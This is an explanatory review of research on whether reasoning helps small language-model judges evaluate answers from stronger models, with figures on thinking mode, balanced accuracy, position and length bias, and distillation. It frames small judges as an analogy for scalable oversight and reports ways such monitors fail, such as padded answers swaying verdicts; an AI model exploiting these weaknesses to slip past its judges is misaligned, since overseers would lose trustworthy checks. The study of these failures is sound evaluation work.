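# Does reasoning help small language models judge stronger ones?

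## What it means for reasoning to help a judge

A language model judge is a language model that evaluates text from another language model, the generator. Judges grade test answers, flag replies that break a policy, and pick the best of several attempts at a problem. A judge can be as large as the generator or far smaller. Size means the number of parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. A small model has up to about 10 billion parameters, while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Many small models can now write a chain of thought, text that works through a problem step by step before giving an answer. Whether that text helps a small judge catch a stronger generator's mistakes depends on what "reasoning" means and how mistakes are counted.

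The obvious ways to check a strong model's output, using human experts or another strong model, are expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) described human evaluation as slow and costly and tested GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model at the time, as a substitute. On the paper's open-ended test conversations, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the comparisons where neither side declared a tie, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. A strong judge costs less than a panel of experts, but it can cost as much to run as the model it judges, and there is no stronger model to check the strongest one.

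A small judge costs little enough to run that it can read everything. It may also judge well, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, multiplying two primes confirms a factorisation at once, though finding the primes may take a very long time. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives this difference as a reason to doubt the common practice of using the strongest available model as judge. It is only a reason for hope, since an answer in ordinary prose contains nothing as easy to check as a product of primes.

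People now train AI systems partly by rating their output, and those ratings have to stay accurate even when the systems outperform the raters. Scalable oversight refers to training methods that use AI's growing abilities to keep human supervision accurate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used a weaker language model in place of the human rater and a stronger one in place of the superhuman system, which made their experiments cheaper and quicker. People therefore read results about small judges both as engineering and as an analogy for human oversight. The analogy is less reliable, because a small model's mistakes may not resemble a person's.

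Judging a strong model differs from training it on weak labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. On language tasks, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its weak teacher and a GPT-4 trained on true labels. A strong student can generalise past its teacher's errors in this way, whereas a wrong answer that a judge accepts goes uncorrected.

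### Judging without an answer key

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This suits open-ended writing, where "correct" means little, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared. The order of the answers also affects the verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave judges two similar answers and then swapped them. GPT-4 returned the same verdict in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Their remedy was to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only when both verdicts agreed. Even then, an answer can win when both are wrong.

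A judge can instead give each answer a score, say from 1 to 10. That takes one call per answer, but the scores can miss fine differences and shift when the judge model changes. Scores are easy to convert into comparisons. For example, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tests scoring judges by checking whether the answer that people or GPT-4 preferred gets the higher score.

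The simplest format is to accept or reject an answer, and a judge that does only this is a verifier. Zhou and colleagues study verifiers that write a chain of thought followed by a one-word verdict. A verdict of accept or reject is the natural format for oversight, because someone has to decide whether to use each answer or hold it back.

Judges sometimes also get a reference answer to compare against. In the experiments that matter here, they don't, because anyone who already had the right answer would have little need for a judge. Researchers still need the right answers to check the judge's verdicts, which is why so much of the evidence comes from mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

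### Three meanings of "reasoning helps"

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a word problem about a grocery bill. The groceries cost $40, the delivery company adds a 25% fee and $3 for delivery, and the customer tips $4, so the total is $57. PaLM 62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, answered $53, leaving out the tip. Suppose a judge with 4 billion parameters must accept or reject that answer.

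The judge may write its own reasoning before giving a verdict. For example, it might add 40 + 10 + 3 + 4, get 57, and reject an answer that isn't 57. Without that reasoning, it has to output "correct" or "incorrect" straight away. Reasoning helps in this sense if the same judge gives better verdicts when it writes reasoning first.

The judge's developers may also have already trained it on reasoning, by giving it worked solutions to imitate or rewarding it for reaching the right verdict. Testing whether this helps means comparing a judge that had the training with one that didn't. The trained judge might do better even when it has to answer immediately.

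The judge may instead see the generator's reasoning, which adds 25% to $40 to get $50, then adds $3 to get $53. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem itself, because it can check each line against the question and notice that none mentions a tip. But it can also follow the reasoning to the same wrong total, because the arithmetic is correct.

Published comparisons often mix up the effect of writing out reasoning with the effect of being trained to reason. Thinking mode, a setting in which a model trained to reason writes a reasoning trace before its answer, involves both. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of judges on Chinese legal questions, switches the mode on and off where a model allows it, which isolates the effect of writing. For other models, it compares a reasoning version with its ordinary counterpart. Those two versions also differ in training, so a gain could come from either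 the writing or the training.

Studies differ just as much in what the judge reads. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, every answer comes with its worked solution, so any reasoning the verifier does is added to the generator's. Kenton and colleagues let the stronger models think in private and passed only their finished arguments to the judge. In that setting, asking the judge for a chain of thought had little effect on the results. Because the setups differ, comparing a figure from one with a figure from the other does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

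An experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that the answer a judge reads can influence the judge's own chain of thought. They had GPT-4 judge answers to 10 mathematics questions, in both orders, for a total of 20 judgements. With the default prompt, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them. When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, the failures fell to 6, and in many cases GPT-4's own working repeated the exact mistake in the answer it was judging. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem separately, without seeing the answers, and pasted its solution into the judging prompt. The failures fell to 3. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems on its own, so inability to do the mathematics doesn't explain all of its failures as a judge. However, the experiment used only ten questions, and GPT-4 is not a small model.

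### Counting a judge's mistakes

A verifier can go wrong by rejecting a correct answer or by accepting a wrong one, and it needs a separate rate for each. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is very misleading when the generator is good. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 90 times without checking anything. A judge that gets 80% of the correct answers right and 80% of the wrong ones is right only 80 times, even though it catches 8 of the 10 wrong answers.

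| Judge | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 90 of 100 |
| Right on 80% of each kind | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 72 of 74 |

A judge that approves every answer is useless, but it can still rank first on accuracy. Stronger generators make this problem worse, because the judge's accuracy equals the share of answers the generator gets right.

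In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) describe a real case from Meta in which 83 of 1,000 replies violated a policy and so counted as positives. One judge caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 harmless replies. Another caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). They argue for balanced accuracy because it determines how much of a true difference between models a judge detects. If two models differ in how often they misbehave, the measured difference is the true one multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1. A judge with both rates at 80% therefore shrinks a true difference of 10 points to 6, and a judge with 50% balanced accuracy shrinks it to zero. They consider plain accuracy adequate for pairwise comparisons, because that format balances the two possible verdicts.

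Someone who means to use the accepted answers has a further question: how many of them are correct? Let p be the share of answers that were correct before any judging. Out of all the answers, the judge accepts a fraction p·TPR that are correct and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − TNR) that are wrong. So

share of accepted answers that are correct = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR))

With both rates at 80%, filtering raises the share of correct answers from 90% to 97% in the example above. If the generator is right only half the time, the same judge raises the share from 50% to 80%, and if the generator is right one time in ten, from 10% to about 31%. The judge is the same in all three cases, so a high share of correct answers after filtering may owe more to the generator than to the judge. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the gain, which is the share correct after filtering minus the share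 correct before.

In the formula, the share exceeds p only if the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, which is the same as having a balanced accuracy above 50%. Judges with the same balanced accuracy can still make different errors. A judge that accepts every correct answer and rejects 60% of the wrong ones scores 80%, and so does a judge that accepts 60% of the correct answers and rejects every wrong one. If the generator is right half the time, 71% of the answers the first judge accepts are correct, compared with 100% for the second, but the second rejects 40% of the correct answers. Which judge is better depends on how much harm a missed error does, so a study that reports only balanced accuracy doesn't give users enough information to choose between them.

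A judge that writes out long reasoning may also run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict, a failure that the two rates do not show directly. Zhou and colleagues count such a case as half an acceptance and half a rejection, as if the judge had tossed a coin. Counting these cases differently would change the scores of judges that reason at length.

### From prompted reasoning to trained reasoning

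In 2022 there was little reason to expect a small model to gain from writing out its steps. Wei and colleagues gave models a few worked examples, eight for most of the arithmetic tests, and then a new problem, without any training. On GSM8K, a collection of mathematics word problems, PaLM with 540 billion parameters solved 17.9% of the problems without a chain of thought and 56.9% with one. All seven models of 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse with a chain of thought. The 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, another Google model, fell from 3.2% to 1.6%. The researchers read the output and found that smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains. They estimated that the method starts to help at roughly 100 billion parameters.

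The paper's figures suggest a less sharp size threshold than its summary does. With reasoning, PaLM 62B rose from 9.6% to 29.9% on GSM8K, and PaLM 8B, which lost a little there, gained four points on MAWPS, an easier set of problems. But the paper's explanations for why small models failed apply directly to judges. Small models were weak at arithmetic, had trouble repeating a familiar pattern with new symbols, and often never produced a final answer that a program could read.

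In a side experiment in the same work, LaMDA 137B solved 14.3% of the GSM8K problems with a chain of thought and 6.5% without. It solved 6.1% when the chain came after the answer and 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots instead of the steps. The benefit came from working in words before committing to an answer. If a judge explains its verdict only after giving it, the explanation cannot have improved the verdict. The sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly puts step-by-step analysis before the score.

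Judging differs from the problem solving that Wei and colleagues measured because a verifier always has just two options, to accept or reject an answer. They note that a model is much more likely to reach the right answer through bad reasoning when it has only two or a few options. A verifier can reject the $53 grocery bill because of its own multiplication error and still be scored as correct.

Earlier research left open how to get smaller models to reason. Developers have since trained small models to reason, and the old size threshold no longer holds for them. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports gains from thinking mode in judges with as few as 0.6 billion parameters.

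## Small judges with reasoning switched on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* switched thinking mode on and off in three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion (0.6B), 1.7B and 4B parameters. Each model got the same prompt in both modes, but the sampling settings differed slightly, following Qwen's recommendations for each mode. A workshop abstract by Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, *How Far Can SLMs Go Without 'Thinking' in the LLM-as-a-Judge Paradigm?*, reports the same experiments, so the two count as one study.

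The judges compared answers from RewardBench, a standard test for models that rate other models' output. Each item has a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. The Chat category covers ordinary conversation, and Chat Hard has pairs that differ in subtle ways. Safety tests whether the judge prefers answers that refuse harmful requests and answers that don't refuse harmless ones. Reasoning covers mathematics and programming. RewardBench normally puts the two answers in random order, but in this study the judges received every pair in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing.

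The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The averages weight the four categories equally.

| Judge | Thinking | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | on | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | on | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 77.9 |
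| Qwen3 4B | off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

Thinking adds between 10 and 11 points on average at every size, but the categories that improve differ. The smallest judge gains 19 points on both Chat and Reasoning, and almost nothing elsewhere. The largest already scores 95% on Chat, so it has little left to gain there, but it improves by 19 points on both Chat Hard and Reasoning. Only Reasoning improves a lot at all three sizes. No judge gains more than 3.5 points on Safety.

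The 0.6B judge scores below 50%, the chance level, on Chat Hard and Safety even with thinking on. The researchers conclude that a judge needs a minimum of ability before reasoning can help. That seems right for Chat Hard, where nothing they tried brought the model up to 50%. It's less clear for Safety, where putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised its score to 58%. Without them, the model may have scored low partly because it lacked the benchmark's standard for what is safe.

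Thinking can also make up for a judge's smaller size, but only on some tasks. The 1.7B judge with thinking on has nearly the same average as the 4B judge with thinking off. They tie on Chat Hard, but the smaller judge is 10 points ahead on Reasoning and more than 12 points behind on Safety. The smaller model with thinking on is therefore a reasonable choice for checking mathematics, but the larger one is better for safety checks.

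Reasoning before giving a verdict also turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones. On Chat Hard, the 4B judge was right with reasoning on and wrong with it off in 22.5% of cases, and the reverse happened in 4.0%. On Chat, the figures are 2.7% and 1.8%, so reasoning hardly changes how many verdicts are right there.

Thinking also helps in other languages. On a random fifth of M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of the test, it raised the 4B judge's average from 75.6% to 84.5%. In Persian the score rose from 70.2% to 83.3%, and in French from 79.8% to 85.9%. The pattern across categories was the same as in English, with scores rising about 20 points on Reasoning and not changing on Chat.

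### Worked examples, rubrics and reference answers

The study also tested four ways to improve the judges with reasoning switched off. The first added three, five or seven example pairs with correct verdicts to the prompt. The second gave the judge a rubric, a short list of what to look for, with a separate one for each part of RewardBench. The third supplied a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger Anthropic model. The fourth ran the judge several times and combined the verdicts. The results for the 4B judge are below, with compute relative to the plain prompt.

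| Method (Qwen3 4B) | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average, all four | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Combined runs | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Thinking mode | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

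Safety is the one category where thinking doesn't lead. The 4B judge scores 95.3% with a rubric and 87.7% with thinking, while the 1.7B judge scores 84.5% and 71.7%. The safety rubrics spell out what a proper refusal contains and penalise answers that hedge or refuse harmless requests. A judge can't derive this policy by reasoning, because someone chose it, so a thinking judge may reason well and still apply a different standard from the one behind the labels. The main results include thinking mode only with the plain prompt, so they don't show whether a judge with both a rubric and thinking would do better still.

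The extra help did not reliably raise the 0.6B judge's scores. The rubric lowered its Safety score from 47.8% to 44.0%, although the paper's text describes rubrics as better on Safety at every size. The reference answer lowered its Chat score from 64.0% to 57.1%. Worked examples were the only aid that clearly raised its Safety score. On Chat Hard, it scored slightly higher with five examples (48.9%) than with thinking (46.6%). The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so a gap of two points may be noise.

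Reference answers, unlike thinking, require a trusted outside source, which is a further problem for oversight. They helped the 4B judge by 8.6 points on Reasoning and 10.3 on Chat Hard, but a stronger model had to write them. If the judge is evaluating that same model, the model's mistakes become part of the standard the judge uses.

### What thinking costs

According to the abstract, thinking takes less than twice as much compute as not thinking, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer carries out. This is correct on average for the two larger judges, which use about 1.8 times as much. The 0.6B judge uses 2.2 times as much on average, and its highest figure is 4.3 times in the Reasoning category, which supplies nearly half of its total gain.

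Reasoning adds this little computation because the judge's prompt is already long. It contains instructions, a question and two answers, so several hundred words of reasoning don't multiply the total by much. Seven worked examples add far more text, because they include seven more questions and fourteen more answers. If the examples are the same every time, though, an operator can process them once and reuse the result, which would remove most of the eightfold increase in computation.

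A count of operations also doesn't measure waiting time. A model can read its prompt all at once but has to write one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, so a judge that uses 1.8 times the compute can easily take many times as long to answer. This delay matters for any system that has to check a reply before a user sees it.

### Consistency under bias

The researchers then tested whether the 4B judge changes its verdict for reasons unrelated to quality. In 1,000 pairs, they swapped the order of the answers or added a line to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred a certain answer. Other lines attached a name such as ChatGPT or "Human Expert" to an answer, gave its author a demographic identity, or included the detail that the assistant volunteers at an animal shelter. For pairs with a verifiable answer, they also had another model make the worse answer longer.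 Consistency is the percentage of verdicts that stay the same after such a change.

Averaged over all six tests, consistency rose from 85% without thinking to 91% with it. It rose from 83.4% to 91.3% when the order of the answers changed, and from 73.9% to 83.5% when the worse answer was made longer. The one clear exception was on Chat Hard, where thinking lowered consistency from 85.7% to 83.7% when a name was attached to an answer. This drop contradicts the paper's report of gains of 5 to 12 points for every bias in that category.

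The order test helps explain the gains in accuracy. On Reasoning, the non-thinking judge changed its verdict in about 24% of pairs when the order changed. One of the two verdicts in each of those pairs is wrong, so they account for about 12 of the 23 points it loses. With thinking on, the judge changed its verdict in under 4% of pairs, so roughly half of the improvement on Reasoning comes from verdicts that no longer depend on the order. On Chat Hard that share is much smaller, and most of the gain comes from pairs that the non-thinking judge got wrong in both orders. These are estimates, because the consistency figures come from a sample and the accuracy figures from the whole benchmark.

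A consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer would give the same verdict in either order. The length test is the most worrying for oversight. On Chat Hard, padding the worse answer still changed 28% of the thinking judge's verdicts, and strong models write long, fluent answers without being asked.

### Scores get worse when the judge explains first

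In other experiments, a chain of thought made judges worse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares two ways of getting a score from a judge. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to every number it could write. The usual method takes the most likely number as the score. The alternative averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. In the paper's example, a judge rates two short stories from 1 to 5. The most likely score is 5 for both, so they tie, but the weighted averages are 3.84 and 3.31, so the first story wins.

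The judges were GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, and three small models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained specifically to evaluate text. Each judged with and without an instruction to give a brief explanation first. On RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B scored each answer separately from 1 to 9. Using the average scores, it preferred the right answer 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one. Using only the most likely score, it fell from 72.2% to 69.6%.

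The researchers' explanation is that reasoning removes useful uncertainty. Without a chain of thought, the judge's probabilities can reflect several assessments of an answer at once. A written explanation settles on one assessment, and the score follows from it. With reasoning, the typical spread of Llama's scores shrank from 0.10 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and small differences between two decent answers disappeared. Averaging the scores from many different explanations might restore those differences, but the researchers didn't try that. They also used only one explanation prompt for each setting.

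When the same Llama model had to pick the better of two answers, its written verdicts were right 58.9% of the time without an explanation and 68.9% with one. This 10-point gain is about the same as Qwen3's on the same benchmark, with the same four categories and both answer orders. Prometheus-2-7B gained 11 points and Mistral-7B only 2.5, while GPT-4o lost about one.

This experiment also suggests that the Qwen3 study may overstate the benefit of thinking. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better with the answers in one order and a 45% chance with the order reversed. Its two written verdicts contradict each other, but the average probability, 67.5%, still favours A. When Wang and colleagues combined the probabilities in this way, Llama's accuracy without an explanation rose from 58.9% to 68.6%, with no extra writing. With an explanation, it rose to 74.2%, so the benefit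 of explaining shrank from 10 points to less than 6. The Qwen3 study compared only written verdicts, and its non-thinking judges might have done better if it had used their probabilities.

Wang and colleagues recommend that small judges score each answer separately, without chain of thought. Llama performed best overall with this setting, more than 5 points above its best result when picking between two answers.

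### Translations, summaries and proofs

*DeepSeek vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones as judges of translations and summaries. The smallest reasoning judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on that larger reasoning model's output. The paper compared this judge with the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B by measuring how closely each one's ratings followed human ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

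The distilled judge did worse. Its average agreement was 0.17 on one set of summaries, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary model, and 0.37 against 0.49 on another. For English-to-German translation it scored 0.31 against 0.48, but for Hebrew and Chinese into English the two models differed by only about 0.01. The distilled judge was somewhat better at rating how coherent and fluent a summary was, but far worse at rating whether it covered what mattered (0.13 against 0.36).

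This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the two judges are different models and distillation may have damaged abilities that rating a summary requires. The ordinary judge also wrote before scoring translations, since the prompt told every model to list the errors first. OpenAI's o3-mini allows a fairer test because the same model can be run at different levels of reasoning effort. Higher effort raised its agreement on English-to-German from 0.47 to 0.58 and on Chinese-to-English from 0.49 to 0.57, but made almost no difference for Hebrew or for summaries. OpenAI hasn't published the size of o3-mini, so these gains may not apply to small judges.

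One of their examples shows how extra scrutiny can hurt, by leading a judge to count faults that a person wouldn't. DeepSeek-R1 took 10 points off a German translation that the human rater had considered faultless. One reason was that the translator had used "kleine" for "little", which the model classed as a major error.

Results are also mixed for grading whole mathematical solutions, where reasoning should help a judge more. *Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested five models on solutions to university and olympiad competition problems that people had already graded. Free-form chains of thought often made the grades less consistent and had no significant effect on how well they matched human grades. Deliberately structured chains of thought recovered the loss and often beat grading without reasoning, with the strongest improvement in models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1.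 The most reliable method, comparing the student's solution with a reference answer in a single step, was among the three best for all five models.

### Thinking helps small judges more than large ones

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that read images as well as text. Each judge saw a question about an image and two answers, and had to say which answer was better on one criterion at a time, such as logic or conciseness. Human annotators had supplied 1,425 such verdicts. In many pairs, each answer is better on a different criterion. One might be more complete, say, and the other more accurate, so a judge can't do well just by picking the answer it prefers overall.

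The researchers switched thinking on and off in InternVL3.5, a family of image-and-text models. Thinking raised the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model's agreement with human verdicts from 59.1% to 61.0% on open-ended tasks and from 62.0% to 65.9% on reasoning tasks. It slightly lowered both figures for the 38B model. For Qwen3-VL, the researchers compared an ordinary version with a separate thinking version. On reasoning tasks, the 8B thinking version scored 70.7%, compared with 56.9% for the ordinary 8B version, and almost matched the ordinary 32B version. The 32B thinking version scored only 2.5 points higher than the ordinary one. Training may account for part of Qwen3-VL's larger gains.

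Thinking also made small judges less likely to favour the same answer in every respect. In reasoning cases where people had found each answer better in some respect, the 8B InternVL judge detected a split 54% of the time without thinking and 70% with it. More reasoning training doesn't always have this effect. Three 7B models trained narrowly on reasoning problems became worse at detecting these splits.

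This reverses the pattern from 2022, when Wei and colleagues found that a chain of thought helped large models and hurt small ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that large judges can now apply a criterion without writing about it first. GPT-4o did slightly worse when it explained its choices, which fits that idea. However, in Xiong and colleagues' reasoning pairs, both answers were correct or both were wrong. The judge was comparing the quality of the reasoning, so its score doesn't show how well it would catch a wrong answer.

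### Why the results disagree

Three differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement: whether the judge was trained to reason or only told to explain, what kind of task it judged, and whether it compared answers or scored them. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) helps to separate these. In its experiment, a judge read what an AI agent had done so far in a household, a web shop or a text game and estimated its progress towards a goal, from 0 to 1. Turning reasoning on reduced Qwen3-14B's error from 0.424 to 0.349, where 0 means that the estimates rise and fall exactly with true progress. This corresponds to raising the correlation from about 0.64 to 0.76. With gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, moving from low to medium reasoning effort changed the error almost not at all (0.324 to 0.322). Both judges are larger than the models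 this report counts as small.

The table includes only comparisons where the judge stayed the same and the reasoning changed.

| Judge | Its task | What changed | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | pick the better answer | thinking mode | 79.1% right | 89.7% right |
| Llama-3.1-8B | pick the better answer | brief explanation | 58.9% right | 68.9% right |
| InternVL3.5-8B | pick the better reasoning | thinking mode | 62.0% right | 65.9% right |
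| Llama-3.1-8B | score each answer | brief explanation | 72.2% right | 69.6% right |
| Qwen3-14B | score an agent's progress | thinking mode | 0.424 error | 0.349 error |

Whether reasoning helps depends most clearly on how the judge gives its verdict. On the same benchmark, with the same kind of instruction, Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 points from explaining when it compared answers and lost almost 3 when it scored them. Comparing two long answers takes several steps, and a small model seems to need to write some of them down. Scoring one answer takes fewer steps, so the useful doubt lost by explaining can outweigh what the explanation adds.

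Training in reasoning probably matters as well. In *Multi-Crit*, the standard prompt told every judge to justify its verdict in detail before giving it, even with thinking off, so InternVL's gain from thinking at 8B came on top of an ordinary written explanation. Shen and colleagues also found a gain on a scoring task for a model trained to reason, whereas Llama's untrained explanations had hurt its scoring. Prompted explanations and trained reasoning may also affect bias differently. Wang and colleagues report that prompted explanations made severe position bias more common, while Qwen3's thinking mode reduced the effect of order. But these comparisons involve different models and tasks, and none includes a small judge scoring ordinary answers one at a time in thinking mode. That experiment would show whether training removes the problem with scores.

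How much a judge gains from reasoning when it compares answers depends on the kind of task. Qwen3's most reliable gains were on Reasoning, and Llama's written choices in that category improved from 55.8% to 75.6%, twice its average gain. In mathematics and programming, the judge can work something out and check it against the answer, while in a summary there is often nothing to calculate. But when Llama scored those same Reasoning answers one at a time, a brief explanation lowered its accuracy from 64.8% to 60.8%, even though the task was easy to check.

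These results don't really contradict one another. On this evidence, reasoning helps most when a small judge trained to reason compares two answers to a question with a checkable solution. The evidence is much weaker for accepting or rejecting a single answer, as a verifier does, because none of the experiments in the table tested that. This task resembles scoring because the judge has no second answer to compare, but it also resembles choosing between two answers because the verdict has only two options.

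### The strength of the judged model

The Qwen3 study can't show whether thinking helps a small judge evaluate stronger models, because it doesn't vary the strength of the models being judged. It uses RewardBench's fixed set of answers and averages the results over all of them. A 4B judge that is right 96% of the time on the Reasoning category may be catching crude mistakes that a current leading model would never make. A hard category isn't a substitute for a strong generator either, because a weak model can write two answers that are hard to tell apart.

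Picking the better of two answers also doesn't show that a judge would reject both if both were wrong. *Multi-Crit* used answers from eleven models, some among the strongest of their time, and dropped the pairs on which three strong judges agreed. The remaining pairs are difficult to compare, but the paper's main results don't separate the answers by the model that wrote them either.

The effect could go either way. Thinking makes a small judge better at solving problems itself, which narrows the capability gap between it and the generator. But if the problem is still too hard, thinking may only lead the judge to its own wrong answer. The Chat Hard results show some of this across judges of different sizes. On the same pairs, thinking added 2 points to the 0.6B judge's score, 14 to the 1.7B judge's and 19 to the 4B judge's. To test how the generator's strength changes the effect, an experiment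 would need to have weak and strong models answer the same questions. It would then need to count separately the wrong answers the judge accepts and the correct answers it rejects, with thinking on and off.

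## Training small judges on reasoning

Developers can train a small model specifically to judge, so that it learns to reason about other models' answers. One way is imitation, in which the small model learns to reproduce judgements that a stronger model wrote. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the small model writes its own judgements and a program rewards those that reach the right verdict. Some developers use both methods on the same judge.

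Imitation starts with a set of judging tasks, each with a question, one or more answers and a known verdict. A stronger model writes a reasoning trace and a verdict for each task, and developers often throw away the traces that end in the wrong verdict. The small model then learns to predict the remaining text one token at a time. If x is the judging prompt, s the trace and y the verdict, training reduces

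loss = −log p(s, y | x)

where p(s, y | x) is the probability that the small model gives to the whole text. This probability is a product with one factor for each token, so the loss is a sum with one term for each token. A token that the model predicted with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token that it predicted with probability 0.1 adds 2.30.

The formula treats the verdict like any other token. If a trace has 300 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict is one of 301 terms in the loss. A small model can therefore lower its loss a good deal by learning the teacher's phrasing, without judging any better.

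### Long traces and large teachers

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that very small models learned less when their training traces were more detailed and came from a better teacher. The models were trained to solve mathematics problems, not to judge answers. The researchers trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 problems and averaged each model's scores on five tests.

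One version of each model learned from long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, and another learned from short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size. A separate comparison used a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, and a small one, Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives the differences in percentage points. Negative values mean that the short solutions or the small teacher worked better.

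| Student | Long traces against short | Large teacher against small |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

Long traces were worse for all five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and better for all five larger ones. The evidence about teachers is weaker, because only the three smallest models learned less from the large teacher, two of them by less than 2 points. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one extra solution moves the average by 0.7 points. Gaps as small as −0.6 or +0.3 could easily be chance. Both models in each comparison had been trained, so a negative number doesn't mean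 that long traces made a model worse than it was before training.

Li and colleagues suspect that small models know too little about the subject to follow a strong reasoner. They support this with a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics, which showed a much smaller gap than the general 1.5B model. They also found that the tokens that became much more or less likely after training on long traces or a large teacher's solutions were mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But", so a student is partly learning the style of careful reasoning.

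A mixture worked better than either kind alone. With one long trace for every four short ones, Qwen2.5 3B averaged 45.9%, compared with 40.3% on long traces alone and 43.4% on short ones alone. Mixing the large teacher's solutions with the small teacher's in the same proportion gave 45.8%, compared with 39.7% and 39.4% when each was used alone. The 3B Llama also did best with a mixture, by about 2 points. If judging works like mathematics, a judge of 3B or less should learn mainly from short traces, but this experiment didn't test that.

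### Retraining a judge on its own traces

Imitation also creates a mismatch between training and use. During training, the judge predicts each score after reading the teacher's trace, but in use it must rely on its own. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) measured the effect of this mismatch in *TRACT* by training Mistral-7B on about 100,000 examples in which GPT-4, the teacher, had written an explanation and a score from 1 to 5. The trained judge's scores were typically off by 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's explanations, and by 0.63 when it read its own explanations of the same examples.

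Their remedy is to train twice. The first round produces a judge that imitates GPT-4. This judge then writes a new trace for every training example, and the researchers keep its traces but replace its scores with the original ones. Then they go back to the untrained model and train it on this new set. The resulting judge was off by 0.45 points whether it read the traces from its training data or new ones of its own.

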